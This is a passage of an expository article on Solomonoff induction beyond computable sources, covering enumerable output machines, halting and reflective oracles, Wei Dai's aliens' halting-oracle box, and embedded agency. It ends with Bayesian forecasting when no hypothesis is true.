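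His enumerable output machines can also revise their output, but only to something later in alphabetical order. The first bit can therefore change only from 0 to 1. Once it stops changing, the same applies to the second bit, and so on, so every bit eventually settles.

An enumerable output machine can print the halting sequence by starting with 0s and changing the nth bit to 1 if program n halts. It can also print Ω by adding up the probabilities of programs that have halted and rewriting the total as it rises. On a monotone machine, the shortest program for the first million digits of Ω has about a million bits. On an enumerable output machine, a program for the same digits needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number one million, so its length is a few dozen bits plus a constant.

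Schmidhuber proves that for every n, some string needs about n bits to describe on an enumerable output machine but only on the order of log n bits on a general machine. He describes such strings as "more random" than Ω. But a program on a general machine may keep changing some bit of its output forever, and no program can identify which programs do this, even if it can revise each guess finitely many times.

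Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2002), in *Church, Cardinal and Ordinal Representations of Integers and Kolmogorov Complexity*, compare how much oracles and endless computation shorten the programs needed to produce whole numbers. Suppose a program may print a whole number as a row of strokes without ever indicating that it has finished. It can print the number of programs among the first 2¹⁰⁰⁰ that stop by running them all and adding a stroke whenever one stops. Such a program needs to contain little more than the number 1,000, whereas a program that has to stop needs about 1,000 bits. Verónica Becher proved in 2001 that a halting oracle allows even shorter programs for some numbers, and the reductions continue to grow with h′ and each later oracle.

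If the program may instead give the number as the difference between two rows of strokes, it can correct any wrong guess by lengthening one of the rows. Its length is therefore the same as with a halting oracle, up to a constant.

Schmidhuber's cumulatively enumerable measures rely on a similar difference. The cumulative probability of a string x is the total probability of everything that begins with x or comes after it in alphabetical order. A measure is cumulatively enumerable if a program can approximate all these totals from below. The probability of the string 01, for example, is the cumulative probability of 01 minus that of 1, the first string after 01 in alphabetical order that doesn't begin with 01. The approximations of both totals only rise, but their difference can rise or fall, so the probability of 01 is limit computable but need not be lower semicomputable.

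This class is larger than M's, and Schmidhuber proves that it contains its own mixture. Up to a constant factor, the mixture gives x the probability that a universal enumerable output machine running on coin flips produces an output beginning with x. Its total loss on Ω is therefore at most a constant, as with M^h, but unlike M^h the mixture is limit computable. Hutter's result about limit-computable semimeasures does not rule this out, because it concerns the class of all limit-computable measures.

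However, the class depends on which of two outcomes an observer writes down as 1, and a physical law is unlikely to depend on that choice. An enumerable output machine can print the halting sequence, but no finite program on it can print the same sequence with 0s and 1s swapped. If one could, the two programs' outputs would bound the halting sequence from above and below, which would make it computable. Schmidhuber's theorems imply that the mixture's total loss on the swapped sequence grows without limit, although no faster than M's total loss, which is only about log₂ n.

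### An oracle for the information one has

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar and colleagues use a more modest oracle, a sequence q that contains all the information available to the forecaster, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. If q is a finite amount of data followed by 0s, M^q is M for a different universal machine. M^q reaches a higher level only if q contains something like h.

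Putting data in q is also different from letting M observe them. After observing a long enough run of 0s, M gives another 0 a probability close to 1. But if the 0s are only in q and M^q starts with no observations, it gives a 1 at least some fixed probability, however long the run. This is because M^q also gives weight to simple hypotheses in which the new sequence starts with a 1.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove two bounds for M^q. One is the limit already mentioned on a rival's advantage, which holds for any data. For data x and a rival with program p, this limit is

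log [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)] + constant,

where M^(p,q) has access to both p and q. The logarithm is the number of bits that reading p would save in predicting x. The other bound holds against every rival, computable or not, but requires that a program p generate the data. The expected advantage of any rival is then at most −log M^q(p), plus a constant. The reason is that nobody can expect to beat the true probabilities, so a bound against a forecaster who uses them applies to everyone.

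Ebtekar and colleagues consider the bound for arbitrary data more useful. The forecaster's information doesn't limit how complex the environment is, so −log M^q(p) may be huge, but it does limit which rivals anyone could build. If a short program generates the rival's program using only q and random bits, then the rival's program contains, in expectation, no more information about the data than the short program's length plus a constant. Assuming a physical Church–Turing thesis, they argue that engineers, too, can produce predictors only in this way.

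Limit-computable rivals can predict the sequence that defeats M^q, but anyone who uses one has to stop it at some time t and take its current forecasts. The stopped rival is an ordinary predictor whose program includes a description of t. If its forecasts have settled by time t, one can replace t with the longest running time of any halting program of at most k bits, for some large enough k. Describing that time takes about k bits, so the rival's advantage is at most about k bits more than the information in its original program.

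These running times grow faster than any computable function. Turing machines with two symbols and five states run for at most 47,176,870 steps if they stop. One six-state machine stops only after a number of steps that has too many digits to fit in the observable universe. A real forecaster will never benefit much from an approach that needs so much time.

This argument depends on log loss. Suppose instead that the forecaster must name the next bit and the loss is the number of mistakes. A sequence whose every bit is the opposite of what M^q predicts makes M^q wrong at every step, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Building this sequence requires a halting oracle for machines with access to q. Ebtekar and colleagues speculate that one could still bound the regret by the information that the rival and this oracle together contain about the data, but they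 leave the proof to future work.

### Matching the level to the agent or to physics

Leike and Hutter think that an ideal predictor must at least be limit computable, because otherwise an ordinary machine could not approximate it. M meets this condition, but M^h does not. This is an argument for choosing the level according to the agent's own power, although the best predictor for a given kind of agent is always beyond that agent. An agent limited to computable forecasts cannot carry out M, nor can an agent with a halting oracle carry out M^h.

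The alternative is to choose the level according to what physics might allow. Schmidhuber describes a universe with simple laws in which the apparently random noise at step n is h(n). A machine can compute this universe's history, but only if it is allowed to revise its output. He therefore thinks that assuming a computable source may be too restrictive for a theory of the whole universe. But he admits that observers might never be able to detect such a pattern, and he ends up preferring the much more restrictive Speed Prior.

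Physics alone gives no reason to stop at any particular level. Since M^A dominates M for every A, moving to a higher level adds at most a constant to the loss, and it covers more possible worlds. But no level covers all of them, because each finite level contains only countably many measures. If nature's constants resemble random draws from a continuum, they almost certainly belong to no finite level. Computable mixtures such as Laplace's rule can still learn such constants, with extra loss that grows only logarithmically. An oracle helps much more when nature contains a specific structure, such as the digits of Ω in order.

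A halting oracle helps only an agent that can use it. If a star flickered according to the digits of Ω, M^h would learn the pattern and M would not. But an astronomer with an ordinary computer could not compute or approximate M^h, and no computable predictor would beat M on that record by more than a constant. If the astronomer could build a halting oracle, so could rival forecasters, and M^h would become the right standard of comparison. The right standard for judging predictors therefore depends on which devices people can physically build, which is the subject of the physical computation thesis. Anyone who also wants forecasts that converge on the true probabilities has to make a further assumption about the source, at whatever level they choose.

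## Reflective oracles

The machines that a universal mixture predicts cannot compute its forecasts. No program can compute the forecasts of M, and the same problem arises when the machines have an ordinary oracle. For example, no program with the halting oracle h can compute the forecasts of M^h.

This becomes a problem when the world contains other predictors. Suppose two traders each use M to forecast the other's trades, then act on the forecasts. Their trades depend on M, which no program can compute, so each trader may not be a computable source for the other. The same problem arises if both traders have h and use M^h instead of M, because no program can compute M^h, even with h.

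### Questions about machines that use the same oracle

A reflective oracle, O, answers questions about machines that can themselves query O. Each machine reads a history x, may toss coins, and either outputs one bit or runs forever. Each query has the form "Does machine T output 1 on history x with probability above p?", where p is a fraction, and O answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. If T always outputs a bit, the answer must be correct whenever the probability differs from p. If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any odds.

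The random answers prevent a contradiction. A program can obtain its own text, so it can query O about its own output. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a machine that queries O on whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if O answers 1 (yes) and 1 if O answers 0 (no). If O answers 1 with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

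- If 1 − r is above ½, O must always answer 1. Then r is 1 and 1 − r is 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is below ½, O must always answer 0. Then r is 0 and 1 − r is 1, also a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is exactly ½, O may answer at random, and r = ½ is consistent.

The oracle O must therefore answer this query with 0 or 1, each with probability ½. If the machine's query used 0.7 instead of ½, O would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3, so that the machine would output 1 with probability 0.7.

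Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can be consistent in this way for all machines at once. Any table of answer probabilities determines how all the machines behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are permissible. A reflective oracle is a table that is permissible given the behaviour it produces. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if the permissible probabilities for each query form an unbroken range. At the boundary they do, because every probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. If the oracle had to answer with certainty, only 0 and 1 would be allowed there, and the theorem would not apply. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to machines that output more than two symbols.

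### How completion produces a universal predictor

Some machines never halt on some histories. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never halts. The full definition requires a single number q, here between 0.5 and 0.8, such that O answers 1 whenever p is below q and 0 whenever p is above it. The oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.3 probability between the two outputs.

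A program with O can find q without running T. It queries O on whether q is above ½, then on whether q is above ¼ or ¾, depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty queries are enough to find q to within about one in a million. If a queried value equals q, the answer is random, but the search still works because q is an endpoint of both halves. Multiplying these completed probabilities along a string gives a proper measure, called the completion of T.

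Completion makes it possible to list all the hypotheses by listing the machines, because each machine's completion is a measure whose forecasts a program with access to O can compute to any accuracy. By contrast, no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else.

The class of completions also contains a predictor, ξ, that dominates every member. If the weights of the hypotheses are computable and add up to 1, an ordinary mixture is enough. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) are harder to use because a program can only approximate them from below, and they add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues handle this with a machine that refers to its own completion. After history x, it outputs the bit a with probability

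Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(xa) / ξ(x),

where the sum runs over the class and ξ is the completion of this very machine. The machine obtains ξ(x) by asking O about itself, which avoids the endless loop of running itself. These output probabilities may add up to less than 1, and completion can only raise them. Multiplying by ξ(x) therefore gives ξ(xa) ≥ Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(xa), which is dominance.

Putnam's argument no longer produces a sequence that defeats the predictor. A machine could try to defeat ξ by querying O on whether ξ gives the next 1 a probability above ½, then outputting the less likely bit. This machine always outputs something, so its measure is in the class and ξ's forecasts converge on its true probabilities. Whenever ξ's forecast differs from ½, the machine outputs the less likely bit with certainty, so the forecast is off by more than ½. If the machine has a 100-bit description, Solomonoff's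 bound limits the expected number of such steps to about 139. After the last such step, ξ's forecast is always exactly ½, and the machine's output probabilities converge to ½.

### An oracle that a program can approximate

The 2015 proof does not show how to construct a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit computable. Their program works in stages. At stage k it assigns answer probabilities, in multiples of 2^(−k), to the first k queries and checks them by running the machines in those queries for k steps. If it finds no inconsistency, it moves on to stage k + 1 and refines the assignment. If no refinement works, it goes back and tries another assignment. Some sequence of refinements continues forever because a reflective oracle exists, and each stage has only finitely many options, so the program's choice at each stage eventually stops changing.

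No machine can use this oracle to solve the halting problem. If one could, it could also compute anything limit computable, including the oracle's answer probabilities. One could then build a machine that calculates how O would answer whether that same machine outputs 1 with probability above ½, and does the opposite. Because this machine calculates the answer probability instead of querying O, its output is not random, so O would have to be right about it, which is impossible.

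When O is limit computable, the class contains every computable measure and some others, and all its members have limit-computable forecasts. It cannot contain every limit-computable measure, because ξ is itself limit computable and, by Hutter's result, no limit-computable predictor dominates all limit-computable measures.

### Players who predict each other

Economists had already studied the traders' problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Their theorem requires each player to choose the best response to their beliefs and to give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do.

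It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues give a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until a fixed step or until the other player defects, then always defects. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. This is no longer true if the class includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

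The strategies that machines with a shared reflective oracle can carry out form a much larger class with the property. To choose between two actions, a player has to compare their expected values, but approximating the values can never confirm that they are equal. If the values lie between 0 and 1, the player can instead query the oracle O about a machine that outputs 1 with probability ½ plus half their difference. The answer identifies the better action, and it can be random only if both are equally good.

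In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who know the game and start with beliefs covering the whole class eventually play close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. If they care little about future rounds, this means choosing almost at random.

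Players who do not know the game may never learn to play best responses to each other. Leike and colleagues describe two players whose initial beliefs make them expect disaster if they depart from a fixed routine. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds forever. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. A player using it picks a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each such player's strategy is within a given margin of the best response approaches 1. These strategies are also limit computable.

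All these results require the players to share one reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. The results can also fail to apply when the game contains noncomputable quantities. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if one adds small random real numbers to the payoffs, exact ties have probability zero and the players fail to learn to predict each other. This does not contradict the results, because the class is countable and such numbers almost certainly put the game outside it.

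### An oracle for the predictor itself

A reflective oracle may divide the probability of machines that run forever in any consistent way, so part of ξ's forecast can be arbitrary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a reflective universal inductor to avoid this. Its oracle answers questions only about the forecasts of a universal mixture over machines that use the same oracle. Machines that run forever contribute nothing to the forecast, as in Solomonoff's original theory.

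Such an inductor exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below, and its forecasts converge for every source in its class. But each machine must fix a limit on its queries for the next bit before making any, so agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, although that number can grow with time. The agents must also share a prior, whereas one reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. It is not known whether each prior determines a unique inductor.

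### Learning a rule for half the bits

Convergence theorems usually require a hypothesis about all the data. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that ξ can also learn from incomplete models, which specify only some features of the data.

One example is a record in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits may be anything. If the odd-numbered bits are coin flips, the whole record has a computable law and M learns the rule with probability 1. But Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that M can fail on other records of this kind. They used M's forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits so that M repeatedly gives the correct even-numbered bit a probability well below 1. Normalized M learns the rule on every such record.

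In Kusum's theorem, an incomplete model consists of two computable functions, l and u, which give a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a 1 after each history. Let μ be any measure that respects these limits, computable or not. Let dₜ be the distance between ξ's forecast at step t and the permitted range, which is zero if the forecast is inside it. Then

E[Σₜ dₜ²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · (K(l, u) + C),

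where the expectation is over records drawn from μ, and C is a constant that does not depend on the model or on μ. This is Solomonoff's bound with the complexity of the limits in place of the complexity of the source. With probability 1, the distance shrinks to zero.

For the repeated bits, both limits equal the previous bit at even positions, and the limits are 0 and 1 at odd positions. The theorem applies to every individual record that follows the rule, because μ can put all its probability on that record. The theorem gives no guarantee about the odd bits, but if the limits have a 50-bit description, the total squared error on the even bits is at most about 17, plus a constant, even if no program can compute the odd ones.

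The proof compares ξ with a corrected version of itself. Whenever ξ's forecast is outside the permitted range, the corrected version moves it to the nearest limit. A program with O can compute ξ's forecasts and therefore the corrected ones, so the corrected version is also in the class. By dominance, it can beat ξ by at most K(l, u) + C bits. Each time ξ gave a probability of only 80% to a bit that the rule makes certain, the correction would save 0.32 bits. Leaving C aside, this could happen at most about 155 times for the 50-bit rule. This argument does not work for M, because M's forecasts are only limit computable and the corrected version need not belong to M's class.

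The same theorem covers rules that give probabilities. Suppose the odd bits describe patients and each even bit records whether a treatment worked, with a probability that depends computably on the description. ξ learns these probabilities no matter how someone selects the patients. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether normalized M can learn such rules, and Kusum leaves that question open. In 2017, Vanessa Kosoy constructed a forecaster that learns from more general incomplete models, which are sets of probability laws like those infra-Bayesianism uses to make decisions. Kusum shows that the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor does so without special design, with an error bound that depends on the length of the rule.

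Kusum also proves a calibration result that holds for every sequence. It covers the steps at which ξ puts the probability of a 1 between 60% and 70%, with less weight on forecasts near the ends of that range. If the total weight of these steps grows without limit, the weighted share of 1s among them ends up arbitrarily close to the range. Otherwise a hypothesis that shifted those forecasts slightly up or down would beat ξ by an unlimited amount.

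### Noncomputable sources that remain out of reach

A predictor that can predict machines like itself cannot necessarily predict every noncomputable source. With a limit-computable O, ξ's total loss on the digits of Ω grows without limit. If the loss stayed bounded, the probability ξ assigns to each correct digit would approach 1. A program with O could then print Ω by starting from enough of Ω's first digits and always choosing the likelier next one. It could use Ω to solve the halting problem, which no machine can do with this oracle. ξ's loss on the halting sequence is unbounded for the same reason, while M^h has bounded loss on both sequences.

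Another reflective oracle might contain h. If a machine runs forever on every history, consistency does not restrict how O completes it, so the completion can encode any sequence. Wyeth and colleagues use this to show that every measure, however noncomputable, is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle does this for all measures, because there are only countably many machines. With an oracle that contained h, ξ would dominate every limit-computable measure, so by Hutter's result ξ could not itself be limit computable.

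## Whether an inductor could learn that a halting oracle exists

One might want a predictor in a noncomputable world to forecast well and also to conclude, after enough evidence, that the world is noncomputable. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that Solomonoff's predictor, M, cannot reach that conclusion, and that no other formal prior fully solves the problem.

### The aliens' box

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens contact Earth and claim that some laws of physics are not computable. They offer to sell sealed boxes that answer one halting question per hour, and they give away a sample. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses M as its prior, which gives halting oracles a probability of zero. It concludes that the sample has been right by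 chance and forbids the sale. Dai thinks enough evidence could convince people that noncomputable phenomena exist, and concludes that M does not fully capture our idea of induction.

M gives weight to computable explanations of the right answers, such as a device that runs each program for an enormous time, and these soon outweigh chance. Suppose the scientists ask about programs 1 to 1,000 in order. Coin flips would give all the right answers with probability 2^(−1000), a loss of 1,000 bits, but M's total loss on them is only about 10 bits, plus smaller terms and a constant.

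M assigns probability zero to the box being right about every program, because its total loss on the halting sequence grows without limit. But this loss grows by only about one bit each time the number of answers doubles, so after 1,000 right answers, M assigns very roughly even odds to another 1,000 in a row.

People whose probabilities for the box's answers are computable face a similar limit. No computable measure gives positive probability to the whole sequence of right answers, because a program could then calculate every answer after some point by always choosing the likelier one. So these people cannot give a 1% chance to the particular sequence that is right. If they don't know the right answers, they can still give a 1% chance to the statement "the box is always right" by spreading the 1% over many sequences that might be right. M cannot represent this kind of uncertainty about mathematics.

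### Yudkowsky's reply

Dai (2009) raised the problem again on another mailing list, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, replied that M is meant to do at least as well as any computable probability distribution that someone might apply to the universe, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. If a person's reasoning is computable, M's mixture includes it, even when the person is reasoning about noncomputable things.

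On this view, M's hypotheses are forecasting methods and need not be models of the world. Someone who believes in the box can then beat M by at most the length of their forecasting program, plus a constant.

A comment on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (Dai 2012) describes a suitable method. Testers ask the box whether a program will stop, then run the program. If the box answers "never", the method predicts that the program won't stop. If the box answers that the program will stop, the method gives it a small chance of stopping at each step. The method also gives some weight to forecasts that ignore the box, in case the box is unreliable.

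Suppose the method uses Laplace's rule, so that after k "never" answers have held up in tests, it gives the next one a 1/(k + 2) chance of failing. Its total loss on 1,000 successful tests is log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. A forecaster who ignored the box and gave each of these programs an even chance of stopping during its test would lose 1,000 bits. If the method's program is 500 bits long, including the part that forecasts the rest of the record, M's loss on the whole record exceeds the method's by at most 500 bits plus a constant.

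M can predict the results of these tests without the box. Whether a program stops within a fixed time is computable, so some of M's hypotheses make the prediction by running the program. The box is more useful to people, who may not be able to run the program for long enough.

### Two boxes with the same digits

A box can help M to predict something noncomputable. Suppose box A displays the digits of Ω one by one, and box B displays each digit a moment later. M can learn to predict each digit on box B from the one on box A, even though no hypothesis in its mixture can generate these digits.

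But the hypothesis "A is a fair coin and B copies A" is computable. On the first 1,000 digits from each box, it loses 1,000 bits in total, whereas a hypothesis that treats the boxes as two independent coins loses 2,000. If the copying hypothesis takes 200 bits to describe, M loses at most 1,200 bits plus a constant.

This limit on the total does not quite prove that M learns to copy, because M could keep making errors on B and offset them with small gains on A. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, ruled this out for normalized M, whose probability for the correct digit on B approaches 1 whatever A displays. The proof has three steps:

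1. If a program reproduces the record so far and then gives B the wrong digit, a computer can detect where the rule first fails. It can cut off the output there, which turns the program into one that marks its own end.
2. The total weight of these programs is therefore at most about 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the record up to and including the wrong digit. Changing the last digit to the right one alters K by no more than a constant.
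3. Along any infinite sequence, 2^(−K) becomes a vanishing fraction of M's probability. The share of M's probability that goes to the wrong digit therefore shrinks to zero.

The same theorem applies to the aliens' box. It is a computable rule that if the box has answered "never" for a program, that program will still be running at the next check. If the box is a true oracle, the rule holds throughout the record, so the probability normalized M assigns to the rule failing at the next check approaches zero. This is true even if the aliens' messages and the scientists' choice of questions follow no computable law.

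The third step relies on a theorem that Lattimore and colleagues knew only from a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version, but they proved convergence in another way and also bounded the errors. For a rule with a k-bit program, the sum of squared errors is at most proportional to k⁴ · 4^k. For a 50-bit rule, 4^k alone is about 10³⁰. Solomonoff's bound for a computable source grows only in proportion to k. They do not know whether the exponential growth is necessary. For rules that give each item one of two labels within a fixed computable time limit, they reduce the bound to about k³, apart from logarithmic factors.

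Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the sum of the unsquared errors can be infinite even if the correct label is always 0. If the items are programs that the box says will never stop, and the label 1 means that a test has proved the box wrong, the expected number of failures under M may therefore grow without limit even though none occurs. Laplace's rule has the same property, because the sum of 1/(k + 2) is infinite while the sum of its squares is finite.

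### Arguments from Tarski and Berry

Dai's objection also applies beyond M. A mixture for machines with a halting oracle allows for the aliens' box, but it gives probability zero to a box that solves the halting problem for those machines. In 2005 Dai therefore considered a prior based on set theory, in which each description of an object in a formal language adds to the object's probability, with longer descriptions adding less. This prior gives a positive probability to halting oracles at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because set theory can describe them all.

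It still leaves something out, because Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. If a formula in the language could pick out exactly the true sentences, one could construct a sentence that was true if and only if the formula did not pick it out, which is a contradiction. A device that correctly judges every sentence of the language therefore cannot be described in that language, and a prior based on the language gives the device probability zero. Dai thinks such a device is very unlikely but not impossible.

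The other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest whole number that no phrase of under twenty words defines". That phrase seems to define the number in only twelve words. Dai takes any probability distribution P and considers the first string whose probability under P is below some extremely small value. If P has a short definition, this description of the string is also short, so a prior that favors everything with a short description should give the string a much higher probability than P does.

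Critics replied that this description does not let anyone compute the string, because M and similar priors are not computable. Dai answered that we cannot be sure physics rules out a device that could find the string.

Dai also gave a version of the argument that is about dominance and does not assume that short descriptions deserve high probability. In a simplified form, let xₙ be the first string to which P gives a probability below 4^(−n). Such a string always exists because the probabilities of infinitely many strings add up to at most 1. Define P′ by choosing a positive whole number n with probability 2^(−n) and producing xₙ. P′ gives xₙ a probability of at least 2^(−n), which is more than 2ⁿ times what P gives it. This ratio has no upper bound as n grows, so P does not dominate P′. A language that can define P may be unable to define P′, but Dai argues that a language one level higher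 in Tarski's hierarchy always can.

Sterkenburg uses a generalized form of Putnam's argument and also concludes that there is no universal prior. These results refute the idea that a formal prior could allow for every possibility that people can describe. They do not refute Yudkowsky's reply, because he claims only that M will match computable forecasters. They also apply to every alternative prior that people can define, so they are not a reason to replace M with another.

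### Is such a device inconceivable?

In the comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Yudkowsky suggested that Tarski's theorem might instead show that the device is impossible. Suppose a device in our universe could correctly answer every question about the universe. We could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this question. "Yes" would be wrong because it did not answer "no", and "no" would be wrong because it did. No universe can contain such a device, so assigning it probability zero is correct.

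Dai replied that his device judges only the sentences of one particular logic, not every statement about the universe. A universe containing the device could be described without contradiction, but only in a richer language. Yudkowsky then asked whether the original logic could describe a similar device that tests sentences against every set separately instead of against the universe of all sets. They disagreed about whether the two devices would always give the same answers, and did not settle the question.

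Dai's reply succeeds for the aliens' box. The box answers questions about ordinary Turing machines, which cannot consult it, so nobody can ask it about a program that does the opposite of what it answers. A noncomputable world may be physically impossible, but it is conceivable, because we can easily describe a consistent world that contains the right answers, such as the row of cells that starts with the halting sequence already in it.

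### Claims that nobody can observe

M can match computable forecasters without assigning a probability to whether the box contains a halting oracle. M's hypotheses produce records of observations, and a true oracle could produce the same record as an ordinary computer that runs each program for a very long time.

Goertzel (2005), responding to Dai's original post, argued that nothing is missing, because no evidence could let a finite mind distinguish something uncomputable from something it merely lacks the resources to compute. Goertzel concluded that the mind should give the two claims the same probability. But anything uncomputable is also uncomputable with limited resources, so equal probabilities would leave no chance that the box is a slow but ordinary computer. A better conclusion is that evidence may never change the relative probabilities of an oracle and a good enough imitation,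 so any preference between them must come from the prior.

Such claims can still matter for decisions. Suppose someone must choose which of two machines to leave running after their death, and wants the chosen machine to run forever. The box classifies one machine as eventually stopping and the other as never stopping. The choice will not affect anything this person ever observes, so good forecasts of their observations are not enough to determine which machine they should choose.

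### Bets on noncomputable numbers

Decisions can also go wrong when the outcomes are observable. Dai first pointed to sequences built to make M guess wrong at every step, and Yudkowsky asked for an example without an adversary. Dai answered with a game based on the Busy Beaver numbers. BB(n) is the most steps an n-state Turing machine can take before halting if it starts on a blank tape. These numbers grow faster than any computable function.

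In the game, a record consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. Before each bit, a player chooses between a guaranteed payment of 2^(−100) and a bet that pays 1 if the bit is 0. The runs of ones soon become so long that always taking the guaranteed payment is far better than always betting on 0, and a person can prove this.

A player who maximizes expected winnings according to M bets on 0 whenever M gives it a probability above 2^(−100). Dai argues that M does so at points in a run that have a simple description, such as when the run reaches twice the length of the previous one. Once the runs are long enough, none ends at such a point, so the bets there lose. Each loses only 2^(−100), but every run contains at least one, so the player falls steadily further behind the person.

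The limit on M's regret does not prevent this, because the errors have almost no effect on log loss. If M gives a 0 a probability of 2^(−99) and a 1 appears, M loses at most about 2^(−98) bits, but that probability is still high enough to make the player take a losing bet. The person has no better computable forecast of the zeros, and wins by using a proof about numbers that they cannot compute. Dai concludes that a computable decision-maker need not use computable probabilities, since it can sometimes prove that one option has a higher expected value than another without calculating either. The example is a real exception but an extreme one, since it depends on the prize being 2¹⁰⁰ times the certain payment.

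### Reasoners who can use the box

In his reply, Yudkowsky also assumes that the competing reasoner is computable. Dai accepts that a computable person cannot beat M at prediction, but asks what would happen if people could use noncomputable physics to think. If a star flickered according to the digits of Ω, a person could predict every flicker by asking the aliens' box one question per digit. M would lose about one bit per flicker if its record contained only the star.

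M's disadvantage depends on what its data includes. If the record also includes the person's questions and the box's answers before each flicker, a computable rule connects the answers to the next flicker, and normalized M learns that rule just as it learns to copy box A. Someone who consults the box in private can still beat M by an unlimited amount.

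## What goes wrong when the true world is not among the hypotheses

The aliens' box could exist only in a world that no program can compute, and M's hypotheses do not include such a world. But realizability, the assumption that the true source is among the hypotheses, can also fail in a computable world if predicting that world takes more computing power than a reasoner inside it has. Evidence that physics is computable would not help the reasoner then.

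### A reasoner inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand and is made of the same kinds of parts as the rest of it.

Alexei resembles AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which uses a version of M to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The environments that AIXI considers are computable, but AIXI itself is not, so it is always more powerful than the world it predicts. Emmy, however, is smaller than her world, and a complete model of it would have to include a complete model of Emmy. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that an agent can't fit a complete model of itself inside its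 own head.

A description of the whole universe might be short enough for Emmy to write down, perhaps a few equations and a simple initial state. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that she might know the true physics and still be able to work out its consequences only very roughly. Bayesian learning requires more than this, because each hypothesis must assign a probability to every observation. If Emmy tried to get these probabilities by simulating her world exactly, the simulation would have to include her running the simulation, and so on without end.

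By Putnam's argument, every computable reasoner leaves out some computable worlds, such as one in which a slightly larger machine runs a copy of the reasoner's program and makes each of its forecasts wrong. Kosoy gives an informal version in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, saying that nobody can reliably tell you what you will do, because you might listen to the prediction and do the opposite.

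This does not prove that our own world is one of those left out, but it probably is, because it contains other people and computers, some more powerful than any given reasoner. Demski and Garrabrant say that this is their real concern, and that a noncomputable world is only an illustration. Reflective oracles let predictors model each other, but only if the predictors have unlimited computing power.

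### Two wrong coins

A small example shows what can happen to a Bayesian without a true hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair, but a forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 1/3 or with probability 2/3, and starts with equal weight on each. Every head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and every tail halves them. After h heads and t tails, the logarithm of the odds is

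(h − t) · ln 2.

The difference h − t is a random walk. With probability 1, it returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes any bound in both directions. The forecaster therefore swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. After a million tosses, h and t typically differ by about 1,000, which makes the odds about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of one hypothesis, although both are equally wrong.

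Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and a forecaster starts with equal weights on two hypotheses, one giving heads a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. Each hypothesis loses an average of log₂ 3 − ½ ≈ 1.085 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for the truth. The mixture's regret bound still holds, so the forecaster's total loss is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis. But after a million tosses, that hypothesis has lost about 85,000 bits more than the truth. During the long periods when the forecaster gives heads a probability of nearly 2/3, heads comes up only half the time. A forecaster who ignored the evidence and kept the weights equal would always give heads the correct probability of one half.

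Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied the same problem with biases of 0.4 and 0.6. They calculated that both hypotheses have probabilities between 1% and 99% in only 27% of cases after 1,000 tosses, and in 0.9% of cases after a million. If one hypothesis is slightly better than the other, its probability eventually approaches 100%, but this can take many tosses. With biases of 0.42 and 0.6, the worse hypothesis, 0.6, still has a probability above 99% in about 15% of cases after 1,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu think this may explain why biologists who use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees often get probabilities close to 100%, even for trees that contradict each other.

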